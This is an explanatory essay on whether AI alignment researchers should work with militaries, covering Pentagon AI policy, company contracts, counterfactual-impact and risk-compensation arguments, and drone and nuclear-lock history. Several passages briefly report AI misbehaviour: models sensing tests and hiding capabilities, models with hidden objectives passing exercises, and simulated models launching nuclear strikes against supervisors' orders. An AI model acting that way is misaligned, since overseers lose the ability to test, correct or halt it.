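# Whether alignment researchers should work with defense institutions

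## What does it mean for an alignment researcher to work with the military?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to keep those systems correctable when they do not. "Safety researcher" is a broader term that also includes people who test AI systems and judge whether they are fit for use. Both groups now have to decide whether to help defense institutions, meaning militaries, defense ministries, and the agencies and laboratories that mainly serve them. Engagement is any work for or with these institutions, from unpaid advice to a salaried job. Abstention is declining that work, whether quietly or through a public pledge, protest or resignation. Most of the argument concerns the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War.

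### What alignment researchers do

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind alignment research to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. This is hard because modern systems learn from examples and scores, which only approximate what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It may learn to please the raters rather than to be right.

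Researchers also disagree about what a system should be aligned to. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a usage at the narrow end of that range, in which a system counts as aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. By that definition, a missile that always hits the target its operator picked is aligned regardless of who is there, but it may not be if the standard is human values. This explains part of the disagreement over military work, because defense institutions have more reason to fund the narrow kind of alignment than the broader kinds.

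Many alignment researchers also work on control, which serves as a backup if alignment fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee a system and adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways.

### Why a military would want this

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) defines an aligned military AI system as one whose objectives, behavior and outputs match the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement set by human commanders. The commanders therefore decide the ethical constraints as well as the goals. Browne works for the US Air Force and Bailey for the National Intelligence University. Their example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. It must respect no-strike zones and cease-fires, and must not look for targets outside its authorization.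 They consider a misaligned system worse than a tool that merely fails, because it is an active liability.

Militaries also want failures they can plan for. Mechanical systems tend to break in repeatable ways, but a target-recognition model may do very well in clear weather and then fail in fog, and its users may not know beforehand which conditions will make it fail. Browne and Bailey argue that the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technology readiness doesn't capture this, since a prototype can pass a field demonstration and still break on inputs unlike its training data. Testing has also become harder because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and hide what it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations that still work under these conditions among the field's priorities.

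Another problem is how to stop a system. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive, requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits their commanders intend. If they can't, they must break off the attack or ask an operator. The directive also repeats a Pentagon principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behavior. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe simulations that show why these requirements matter. Xu and colleagues tested twelve language models in 2025 and found cases in which a model launched nuclear strikes against its supervisor's commands. The wars were simulated and the models are now old, but commanders would still want to prevent such behavior.

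On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which tells agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Many alignment researchers would accept that as a description of their job, although the definition doesn't specify whose objectives the system should pursue.

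### How the question became practical

Technology companies used to keep their military work as quiet as possible because it drew protest, according to *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026). In 2018, Google publicly gave up follow-on work on Project Maven, a program for analyzing drone footage. The industry's reluctance may never have been as widespread as the coverage of Maven suggested. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) finds that most commercial AI firms are willing to work with the Pentagon. But some companies that employ alignment researchers did have restrictions on military work, which they began lifting in 2024.

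OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms of service that year. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has outlined the deals that followed. OpenAI signed a deal with Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, and in June 2025 a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic, which has a reputation as one of the most safety-minded developers, partnered with the defense contractor Palantir to offer its models for US defense and intelligence work, and won its own $200 million contract.

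In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a secure but unclassified AI platform. By its own count, more than 1.3 million of its personnel used the platform in the first five months. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use." It listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, though the German broadcaster DW counted seven, without Oracle. The approvals cover both networks that handle secret data and the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic was missing from the list after a dispute over its restrictions on military use.

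The pace has not slowed since. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, December 2026) reports on plans for a new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### Forms of engagement

The kind of work strongly affects what a researcher can see, change and publish. Public advice, such as papers, testimony to a legislature and comments on a policy, involves the loosest tie to the military. The adviser sees only public documents, changes things only by persuading someone, and can publish everything.

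Work based on public documents can still be useful. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) discusses the Pentagon's published definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is one that attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes ago, and the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may hunt down individual tanks. Alignment researchers study this sort of gap between an instruction and its intent, and they can find gaps like this one without a security clearance.

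Members of an advisory board get briefings. Cleared advisers, who are outside experts the government permits to see classified information, get classified briefings. Board members can make recommendations to senior officials, who are free to ignore them. Boards often publish reports, but members cannot publish the classified information they learned, and a cleared adviser may have to submit later writing for review. The June 2026 memorandum ordered officials to start setting up a looser arrangement, a "strategic reserve" of AI experts outside government who would help as needed.

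A researcher doing funded basic research stays at a university or nonprofit and takes money from a body such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Grantees know the agency's stated goals but seldom see its weapons. They choose their methods and can normally publish the results, but have no say in what the military later builds. The grants can also have aims other than research. Widder and colleagues, cited by Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, analyzed Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023 and found that even programs for "basic" research could set criteria such as training students for the defense workforce.

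Researchers who do testing and evaluation work directly with the system and see its failures. A bad test report can delay a weapon, though the tester does not make that decision. Under the 2023 directive, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exceptions are mainly supervised defensive systems and non-lethal ones. Testers can publish much less than grantees. Test results may be classified, and the White House now wants to review even the standardized testing methods before agencies publish them.

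A researcher at a company that sells to the military can shape a model before the military uses it, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or to admit uncertainty. This arguably gives the researcher more influence over the technology than a tester has, but that influence weakens after delivery. Most of the people who built the model can't see its classified uses, and the June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The employer decides what its staff may publish. It also signs the contracts, so a researcher can end up working with the military this way without having chosen to.

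Direct employment usually gives researchers the widest view of the military's work, though secrecy rules let even employees see only the projects they need to know about. Employees can write the requirements that contractors must meet. They can also publish, within limits. Browne and Bailey's paper is one example. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, presented their paper at a leading machine-learning conference with a note that the views were their own.

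### Forms of abstention

A researcher who quietly turns down a military grant or job remains fully free to publish but loses the chance to see the work from inside. Nobody else learns of the refusal, so it can affect only that project, and it will have little effect even there if an equally good candidate takes the place. Someone who signs a public pledge gives up the same access but tells colleagues and employers where they stand, which may influence some of them.

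Employees who protest through letters, petitions, sit-ins or strikes can still see what happens inside the company, and they can threaten to withhold work that their employer needs. Both they and people who resign have a duty of confidentiality, but people who resign can say publicly why they left. They can also describe the company as it was, though their knowledge of it becomes more outdated every month. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, quit after a period of leave. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that she had been on leave since Google signed its Pentagon agreement and that her last day was October 20, 2026. Whistleblowers publish what they saw inside, and they risk prosecution if it is classified.

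Refusing to work with the military is easier for some researchers than for others. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia observe that tenured professors are freer to act than early-career researchers, and that international students may face extra risks if they protest. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that universities wrongly treat accepting military money as a matter of individual preference, and that those who refuse the money therefore face the career penalties alone.

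Alignment researchers who refuse to work with the military cannot stop it from using their published work. Alignment research is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military ends. A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more closely could do the same for a targeting assistant. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia trace the concept of dual-use to the United States in the 1980s, where it was a strategy for managing and expanding military innovation. They think that knowledge becomes dual-use partly because civilian and military researchers produce it together, and that refusing to collaborate therefore still matters.

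### Three questions that people run together

People debating engagement tend to shift between three questions that can have different answers: whether the work is morally permissible, whether it has good effects, and whether the research field should have a common policy.

Permissibility is about what a person may take part in. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia believe that killing a human being is always a profound and irreparable harm. Someone who shares that belief may refuse to help build a weapon even after seeing proof that better alignment would spare bystanders, while someone who thinks national defense is legitimate, or a duty, may see nothing wrong with the same job.

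The question about effects is about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes part and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a tester would catch ten dangerous faults in a drone's software, and the next candidate for the job would have caught eight. The tester's counterfactual impact is two more faults caught. A full account must also include the good the tester could have done in another job, and any effect the extra reliability has on how people use the drone. These are much harder to estimate, and most of the disagreement is about them.

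A common policy covers many researchers at once, so judging individual cases does not settle it. One researcher who advises the Pentagon probably changes nobody's opinion of the field, but several hundred might. The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from Huawei, the Shanghai AI Lab, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Bengio and colleagues call research on managing AI's risks an area of mutual interest between competitors. That kind of cooperation could suffer if alignment research looked like one country's weapons program, though this is a guess. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) expresses doubt that a single policy could fit every sector and nation. It recommends that each institution publicly declare its own guidelines, and that students and junior researchers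 do classified work only if they opt in.

### The main positions

- Supporters of engagement argue that militaries will build AI whether or not alignment researchers help, so that staying away only makes the resulting systems less safe. Some add that military demand for reliability could fund alignment research on a scale that private donors cannot match.
- Supporters of refusal, such as Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, hold that collaboration makes weapons work normal and feeds it with talent. They want researchers to decline where they can, and to organize.
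- Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work with defense and diplomacy experts on arms control, for instance by building tools to verify that countries keep agreements on military AI.
- Others would engage on conditions. A researcher might accept testing but not weapons design, and a company might sell its models with use restrictions, meaning contract terms or policies that forbid certain uses.
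- The Pentagon rejects such conditions from its suppliers. Its policy, as summarized in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, is that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models.
- *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* would take the choice out of individual hands, with formal rules that require institutions to review the risks of military work and protect people who refuse it.

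## Would military AI be less safe if alignment researchers stayed away?

The main argument for engagement has four premises:

1. Militaries will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help.
2. Alignment researchers would make those systems safer than their replacements would.
3. The improvement lowers expected harm, meaning the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.
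4. No larger cost offsets that improvement.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. The first two are about who does the work and what changes if somebody declines it. The last two need separate treatment because they raise different worries. A more reliable drone could do more harm in total if commanders used it more often, and a researcher who improves one weapon might make weapons work more respectable for everyone else.

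### The argument over AICRAFT

In early 2026 the company AE Studio invited alignment researchers to apply to AICRAFT, a project with DARPA funding. The announcement started an argument on an online forum where many of them post. One strongly anti-war commenter compared it to an oil company recruiting people at an environmental conference to work on greener drilling. The company could use their expertise, but that isn't what the conference is for. The commenter also thought that militaries are about the worst actors to help, because they want AI that is dangerous by design and better alignment lets them make it more dangerous.

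Someone replied to the commenter, accusing them of putting moral purity ahead of cause and effect. If alignment researchers refused all Pentagon money, this person argued, the Pentagon would still build AI with whatever alignment the remaining people could manage, and the refusal would produce the outcome the refusers feared. On this view, all that matters is whether the research makes a catastrophe less likely.

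The reply is right that refusing has consequences, but it doesn't fully answer the oil comparison. The comparison includes the causal claim that greener drilling might lead to more drilling, which has nothing to do with purity. The moral objection also stands, since a getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had a second driver. The counterfactual argument will persuade only people who already accept that consequences should settle the matter.

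### Would the systems exist anyway?

Gregory Allen, who had led a study of AI for the US intelligence community, made an early case for researchers' involvement in Nature's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018). Google had just announced that it would leave Project Maven, after roughly 4,000 of its 85,000 employees signed a petition. Allen thought the military would adopt AI as inevitably as it had adopted electricity, and would need talented researchers' help to stay within ethical limits. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, took a similar view that summer, after more than 2,400 AI researchers pledged not to build such weapons. He told Knight (2018), a journalist at MIT Technology Review, that researchers should go beyond opting out by explaining their concerns to the military and helping it understand what AI can't do.

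Allen's forecast has held up very well for military AI in general. In the AI strategy the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Hegseth ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" force. He set up seven projects, including one in which elite combat units work with technology innovators to try out new ways of fighting with AI, and one on AI agents that would help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. He also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

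The Pentagon mostly buys its most advanced AI from a handful of companies rather than building it. "They will build it anyway" therefore means that some other company will sell it, and so far one always has. Microsoft and Amazon kept bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract after Google left Maven, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense*. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline.

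The premise that military AI is inevitable is weaker for any particular system. A military that will certainly have AI in 2030 may still not get a given drone this year if the only team that understands its software leaves. Most researchers are deciding about a particular project, so the inevitability of military AI in general matters less to their decision than it seems to.

### What one researcher adds

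Suppose a drone's software has ten serious faults. An alignment researcher would catch eight of them, and the person who would otherwise get the job would catch six. If commanders act on half of what testers report, the military would fix four faults with the researcher and three with the replacement. Although the researcher would find eight faults, hiring them instead of the replacement would get only one more fixed.

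In general the gain is the share of findings that commanders act on, multiplied by the difference between what the two people would find. It is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Situation | Fixes with the researcher | Fixes without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The replacement is equally good | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Commanders act on one finding in ten | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
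| The researcher persuades commanders to act on three-quarters | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Nobody takes the job, and the drone enters service anyway | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A researcher's ability to persuade commanders can matter more than skill at finding faults. Commanders may also be less likely to fix the two extra faults than the others, although the one-fault answer assumes no difference. The faults that only a specialist would find are probably strange ones, such as a model behaving differently when it detects a test, and these may be the hardest to explain and the most expensive to fix.

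The net effect of taking the military job also depends on the work the researcher gave up. If they would otherwise have spent the year on a civilian project that prevented as much harm as fixing one and a half drone faults, a gain of one fault in the military job becomes a net loss of half a fault. But the civilian project could also have found a replacement, so only the difference between the researcher and that replacement counts. People who make this argument often account for the replacement in only one of the two jobs.

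There is little direct evidence on whether alignment researchers would find more flaws than military testers do. They know more about deceptive models than a typical military tester, and probably much less about radio jamming or rules of engagement. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* offers some indirect evidence from interviews with executives. Many of them thought that Pentagon officials lacked the technical knowledge to judge AI products, and that some contracts therefore went to the firms with the best marketing. If they were right, an expert who can tell a good system from a well-advertised one would be useful, provided that officials listen.

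### Who would take the job instead?

If alignment researchers stayed away, the Pentagon would probably still find plenty of people to work on its AI. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) describes a survey by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. In spring 2020, CSET emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six US cities, and 160 replied. Of these, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

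In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one imaginary contract and said whether they would work on it. Of the 21 people asked about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing, compared with 42% of the 19 asked about making US soldiers more effective with augmented-reality headsets. Both groups were small, and a headset is very different from a weapon that picks its own targets.

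The research organization RAND asked about lethal uses more directly in a survey of 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. ExecutiveGov (2022) reported that at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which later compared the two surveys, put discomfort with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised at 71%. But CSET points out that people may be uncomfortable with a use and still accept the work. Response rates were also very low, at 4% for Aiken and colleagues and 1.1% for RAND, so people with strong feelings about the military could have skewed the results in either direction.

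Companies seem even more willing than their staff. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* is a 2023 doctoral thesis, put online in 2025, with fieldwork from around 2020. It surveyed decision-makers at 111 US firms and interviewed 15 of them. About 65% of the firms were comfortable with the military using their products for lethal purposes, and 11% were not. None of the interviewees called ethics a "deal breaker" for their firm. Paperwork put them off much more, and 88% found Pentagon contracts slower and harder to compete for than commercial ones. The sample leans toward willing firms, since more than three-quarters had already held a Pentagon contract. The author also worked for the Pentagon and told the participants so.

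All this evidence predates ChatGPT, and none of it is specifically about alignment researchers. Still, it suggests that one researcher's refusal would rarely leave a job empty. It also gives some support to the forum reply's claim that the replacements would be worse. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, most people who felt negative about Pentagon work cited discomfort with how the military might use the work, while only a minority of those who felt positive did. If the worried people stay away, the people who remain will worry less about misuse. They may be less likely to look for certain problems or to object when they find them, even if they are no less competent.

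Top talent may be harder to replace. In his strategy, Hegseth told the whole department to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI staff, which suggests he considered good people hard to get. The best recent account from an alignment researcher is Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner spent months trying to keep Google from signing a Pentagon deal without binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten people it could not easily replace might change its mind.

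His experience also bears on how many findings an institution acts on. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, sent him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment, and Google signed anyway. This is one man's account of a company rather than a military, but almost none of his recommendations seem to have been acted on.

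### Do militaries want the same thing as alignment researchers?

If commanders want what alignment researchers want, they will probably act on most of the researchers' findings. AE Studio made this case in the AICRAFT announcement, arguing that military demand will push alignment research forward because a military can't field a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves differently when conditions change. According to the forum reply, the Pentagon also has the incentive and the budget to solve alignment in ways that the leading AI companies currently do not.

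Commanders and alignment researchers both want a system that stays within its authority, gives its operators truthful information and stops on command. Lushenko (2024) found in *Trust but verify* that US service members' trust in AI depends on its technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 made steerable AI a research priority.

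But a military can still field an unpredictable system even if it shouldn't. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve systems they do not trust. In the January strategy of the Department of War, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment and may have meant it loosely, but the rest of the strategy also favors speed. Officials must report every month on how fast they are deploying AI, and must remove obstacles to rapid fielding, including in testing and certification. A new board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The June memorandum does not change this, because a military can pay for alignment research and still field its systems before the research is finished.

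Competition tempts militaries to deploy AI hastily. A commander who expects the enemy to have drone swarms next year may reasonably prefer a swarm that fails one time in twenty to no swarm at all. An alignment researcher who worries about rare catastrophes would want to know what happens when it fails.

The incentive also covers only the failures that the military can see. A model that has a hidden objective but behaves perfectly in every exercise looks the same to the military as an aligned one. Alignment researchers might be able to tell the two apart, which is a good reason for them to get involved but not a reason to expect that the military will ask them to.

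The goals themselves differ over obedience. An AI system that ranks targets for a commander might receive an order that a military lawyer has approved but that will kill many civilians for a small military gain. A system aligned with the commander would rank the targets, while one aligned with wider moral constraints might object or refuse. The Pentagon's position is fairly clear. Hegseth's strategy calls for models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, so the Pentagon would consider a model that refuses a lawful order defective. Aiken and colleagues quote an older remark by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who opposed military uses of AI because military organizations "put duty before morality."

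Plainly illegal orders should be an easier case, since soldiers have a duty to refuse them. But a perfectly obedient machine would carry them out, and it would replace people who might have refused. Better alignment, in the narrow sense of obedience, could therefore remove a safeguard.

The anti-war commenter wanted AI to have firm moral principles, such as peace and respect for the law. The reply dismissed this as a wish rather than a technical proposal. That is a bit unfair, because companies already train models to refuse some requests. This training is unreliable, but so is training for obedience, which people don't dismiss as a wish. The bigger obstacle is that the military doesn't want to buy models that refuse on principle. An alignment researcher at a defense institution can probably expect support for work on deception and shutdown, but very little for work on when a system should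 refuse.

### What if many researchers refuse together?

The worked example treats everyone else's choice as fixed. Suppose instead that fifty people could do the tester's job about equally well and that the Pentagon needs ten of them. The first forty refusals change nothing, since someone else can step in each time. But if forty-five people refuse, only five are left, and the other five jobs stay empty or go to people who catch far fewer faults.

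Whether researchers staying away would make military AI less safe depends on how the military responds. The forum reply assumed that it would field the systems anyway, with more faults. The military might instead delay them, because senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons and may hesitate without a credible test report. But that rule comes from a Pentagon directive rather than a statute, so Hegseth's new board may be able to waive it. Under the current leadership, the reply's assumption seems more likely to be correct.

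A group can also refuse in order to get better terms. Turner hoped that if Google joined Anthropic in saying no, the Pentagon would have to accept some limits, but OpenAI and then Google signed. The threat of a joint refusal still had some effect. Turner quotes press reports that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because its employees had protested before and the company might back out again.

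The counterfactual argument can take this into account. Suppose a successful joint refusal would win terms that prevent 300 faults, and a researcher sees one chance in a hundred that their own refusal decides whether it succeeds. Refusing then prevents three faults on average, more than the one they would prevent by taking the job. If the chance is one in a thousand, refusing prevents only 0.3 faults on average, so taking the job is better. Nobody knows these probabilities, but they are clearly higher when the researchers are few, hard to replace and in touch with one another.

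The effect of a refusal also depends on which work the group withholds. If the engineers who build a targeting model refuse together, it may never be built, but if only the testers refuse, the model will still exist and nobody competent will have checked it. Alignment researchers who do testing mostly don't build the models, so their refusal is much more likely to stop a weapon if the engineers join it.

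## Does making military AI more reliable make its use more likely?

The argument for engagement has a third premise, that safer systems lower expected harm. That premise could be false even if every fix works. Suppose commanders hold back a drone because it sometimes attacks the wrong vehicle. Researchers fix the fault, and commanders start sending the drone on missions they would once have given to a human crew or not flown. Total harm can then go up even though each flight is safer, because there are more flights and the drone also kills people when it works as planned.

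The Pentagon expects more reliable AI to be adopted more widely. AI Forge, a university research program that DARPA set up with civilian agencies, covers control, resistance to attack, and interpretability (working out why a model does what it does). DARPA's hypothesis is that such research "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies." In keynote slides on the Pentagon's AI assurance work, Johnson (2025) lists writing assurance policy under "Drive Adoption." According to SOFREP's *Flexibility and Trust at the Center of Pentagon's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the department's responsible AI strategy warned that without trust "warfighters and leaders will not employ AI effectively."

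These officials see wider use as a benefit. Their statements don't prove that wider use will follow, since anyone running a research program has to promise that it will be useful. But a researcher who joins AI Forge can't claim that wider military use was unforeseeable.

### A simple model

Total harm can be written as *H* = *N*(*ph* + *g*). Here *N* is the number of times the military uses the system, *p* is the chance that it fails in a given use, *h* is the harm per failure, and *g* is the harm it does when it works as intended. (The formula counts *g* even in the uses that fail, which matters little when failures are rare.)

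Suppose that *h* is 10 and *g* is 1, and that alignment work cuts *p* from 0.10 to 0.02. Failures become one-fifth as common, but harm per use falls by only 40%, from 2.0 to 1.2, because the intended harm remains. Total harm rises if use grows by more than about 67%, since 167 uses now do about as much harm as 100 did before. For a system that does no harm when it works, such as a supply drone, *g* is zero, and use would have to grow more than fivefold before total harm rose.

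| Harm when the system works (*g*) | Harm per use before | Harm per use after | Rise in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 8% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 67% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 400% (fivefold) |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 800% (ninefold) |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | No rise can cancel it |

*g* is negative when the system replaces something worse. For example, a guided weapon may destroy one truck where artillery would have flattened a street. In the last row, the improved system prevents more harm than it causes, so wider use is good, but only for missions in which it replaces artillery. At first, a new weapon may mostly replace others on missions that commanders already have to carry out. Later, it may be used for strikes that nobody would otherwise have ordered. If so, measuring *g* early will make wider use look better than it is.

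People will also disagree about *g* because they disagree about the war. Someone who thinks the targets are legitimate may hardly count their destruction as harm. A pacifist will count all of it, and at *g* = 10 the safety work achieves almost nothing.

The size of *h* matters just as much. Many alignment researchers worry mainly about rare catastrophes, for which *h* is large. If *h* is 1,000 and *g* is still 1, the same improvement cuts harm per use from 101 to 21, and use would have to rise almost fivefold to cancel the benefit. Wider use is therefore a much weaker objection to work that prevents catastrophes than to work that makes an ordinary weapon a bit more dependable.

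### What car safety suggests

People often take more risks when a safety measure protects them, which economists call risk compensation. The classic evidence is about cars. *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a study by the economist Sam Peltzman, found signs that drivers took more risks after the government began regulating car safety. Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other researchers' findings that seat belts and federal standards substantially reduced deaths among occupants.

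Later researchers also found some risk compensation, but disagreed about how much. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, wrote that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found offsetting behavior, but had used aggregate data, which can't show whether the drivers who got the new devices were the ones who changed their behavior. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites cleaner evidence from a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. A compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while accidents per race increased.

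A text on traffic safety from Science Serving Society expresses the offset as a number, *f*, which is −1 if behavior cancels the whole expected benefit and between −1 and 0 if it cancels part of it. In the worked example, harm over a hundred uses is expected to fall from 200 to 120. If use rises by 30%, harm falls only to 156, and *f* is about −0.45. The text reports that real responses vary more widely than the term "risk compensation" implies, so there is no standard value to apply to drones.

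The offset could well be larger in war. Drivers can die in their own crashes, which limits how much extra risk they will take. A commander who sends a drone is in much less danger, and the people near the target would bear the added risk, as pedestrians do in Peltzman's account.

The effect on use probably also depends on which faults researchers fix. A drone that crashes or attacks its own side harms the commander's forces, so fixing those faults gives the commander a strong reason to use it more. If the drone tends to mistake civilians for fighters, the harm falls mostly on other people. Fixing that should save lives without adding nearly as many missions, unless the commander was already limiting the drone's use to protect civilians.

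### What experiments with drones found

There is little direct evidence on whether militaries use AI more as it becomes more reliable. The closest experiments are about drones, which remove a different obstacle to using force, the danger to a crew.

In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, asked people to imagine a territorial dispute. Half read a scenario involving drones, and half read the same scenario with crewed aircraft. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports that almost 52% of 259 Americans recruited online would send drones into the disputed area, given a 50% chance of losing them, and that fewer would send crewed aircraft. (CNAS puts the drop at 10 percent but calls a 27-point gap on the next question much smaller, so one of the figures is probably wrong.) Groups of 656 experts and 263 people in India also preferred to send drones, by smaller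 margins. Only 23% of the Americans would shoot down an enemy aircraft in response to losing a drone, compared with 64% in response to losing a crewed aircraft.

People may infer from the choice of a drone that, for example, the mission is too dangerous for troops. To avoid this, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops were used. In three experiments, support for the attack did not differ between drones and troops. That casts some doubt on the CNAS result, although CNAS compared drones with aircraft rather than with ground troops.

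A survey experiment described in The American Prospect varied something closer to reliability, a mission's chance of success. Respondents gave the most support to a mission that succeeded without casualties. Each drawback reduced their support, and a low chance of success reduced it least. The public may therefore not care much whether a weapon works, though the officers who plan missions presumably do.

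In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) compared military responses to the loss of drones and crewed aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, and none of them proposed a military strike. The other three had lost a plane with four crew members, and all three proposed strikes. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Seven games are too few for statistical analysis, but in a survey experiment with 158 military officers, respondents also favored a stronger response to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot had been rescued.

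In *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), Lin-Greenberg says that countries are increasing "the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force." He expects confrontations to become more frequent but generally milder, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. In the model, *N* goes up while the harm per use goes down. His experiments can't show which effect is larger, and he doesn't conclude that drones make the world safer overall.

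The reassuring half of his finding may not apply to alignment work. The players stayed calm because no American had died. Better software in an existing drone doesn't remove anyone else from danger, so it could encourage commanders to use the drone more without making the other side react more mildly.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons designers face an "always/never" problem, which is that a weapon must always work when a proper order comes and never work otherwise. Around 1960, American inspectors found that it was far from solved at NATO bases in Germany and Turkey. A history of nuclear locks from Columbia University describes aircraft on alert with working nuclear weapons on board, foreign pilots in the cockpit, and an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine as the only sign of American control.

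Weapons scientists proposed a coded lock, later known as a permissive action link, that would keep a weapon from working until someone entered the right numbers. The US military resisted, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. According to the Columbia history, the military eventually accepted the locks because they gave it more freedom. To make its weapons harder for an enemy to destroy or capture in a crisis, it could spread them out and still control their use.

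The number of weapons did go up. President Kennedy had stopped sending warheads to allied forces in January 1961, when about 500 were in place. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), a declassified record in the National Security Archive, describes how officials explained to a congressional committee in May 1962 why he was starting again. The Pentagon had studied how to control and protect the weapons, had taken some protective measures, and now wanted to send about 1,000 more. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, told the committee that the warheads would be sent before the locks were installed.

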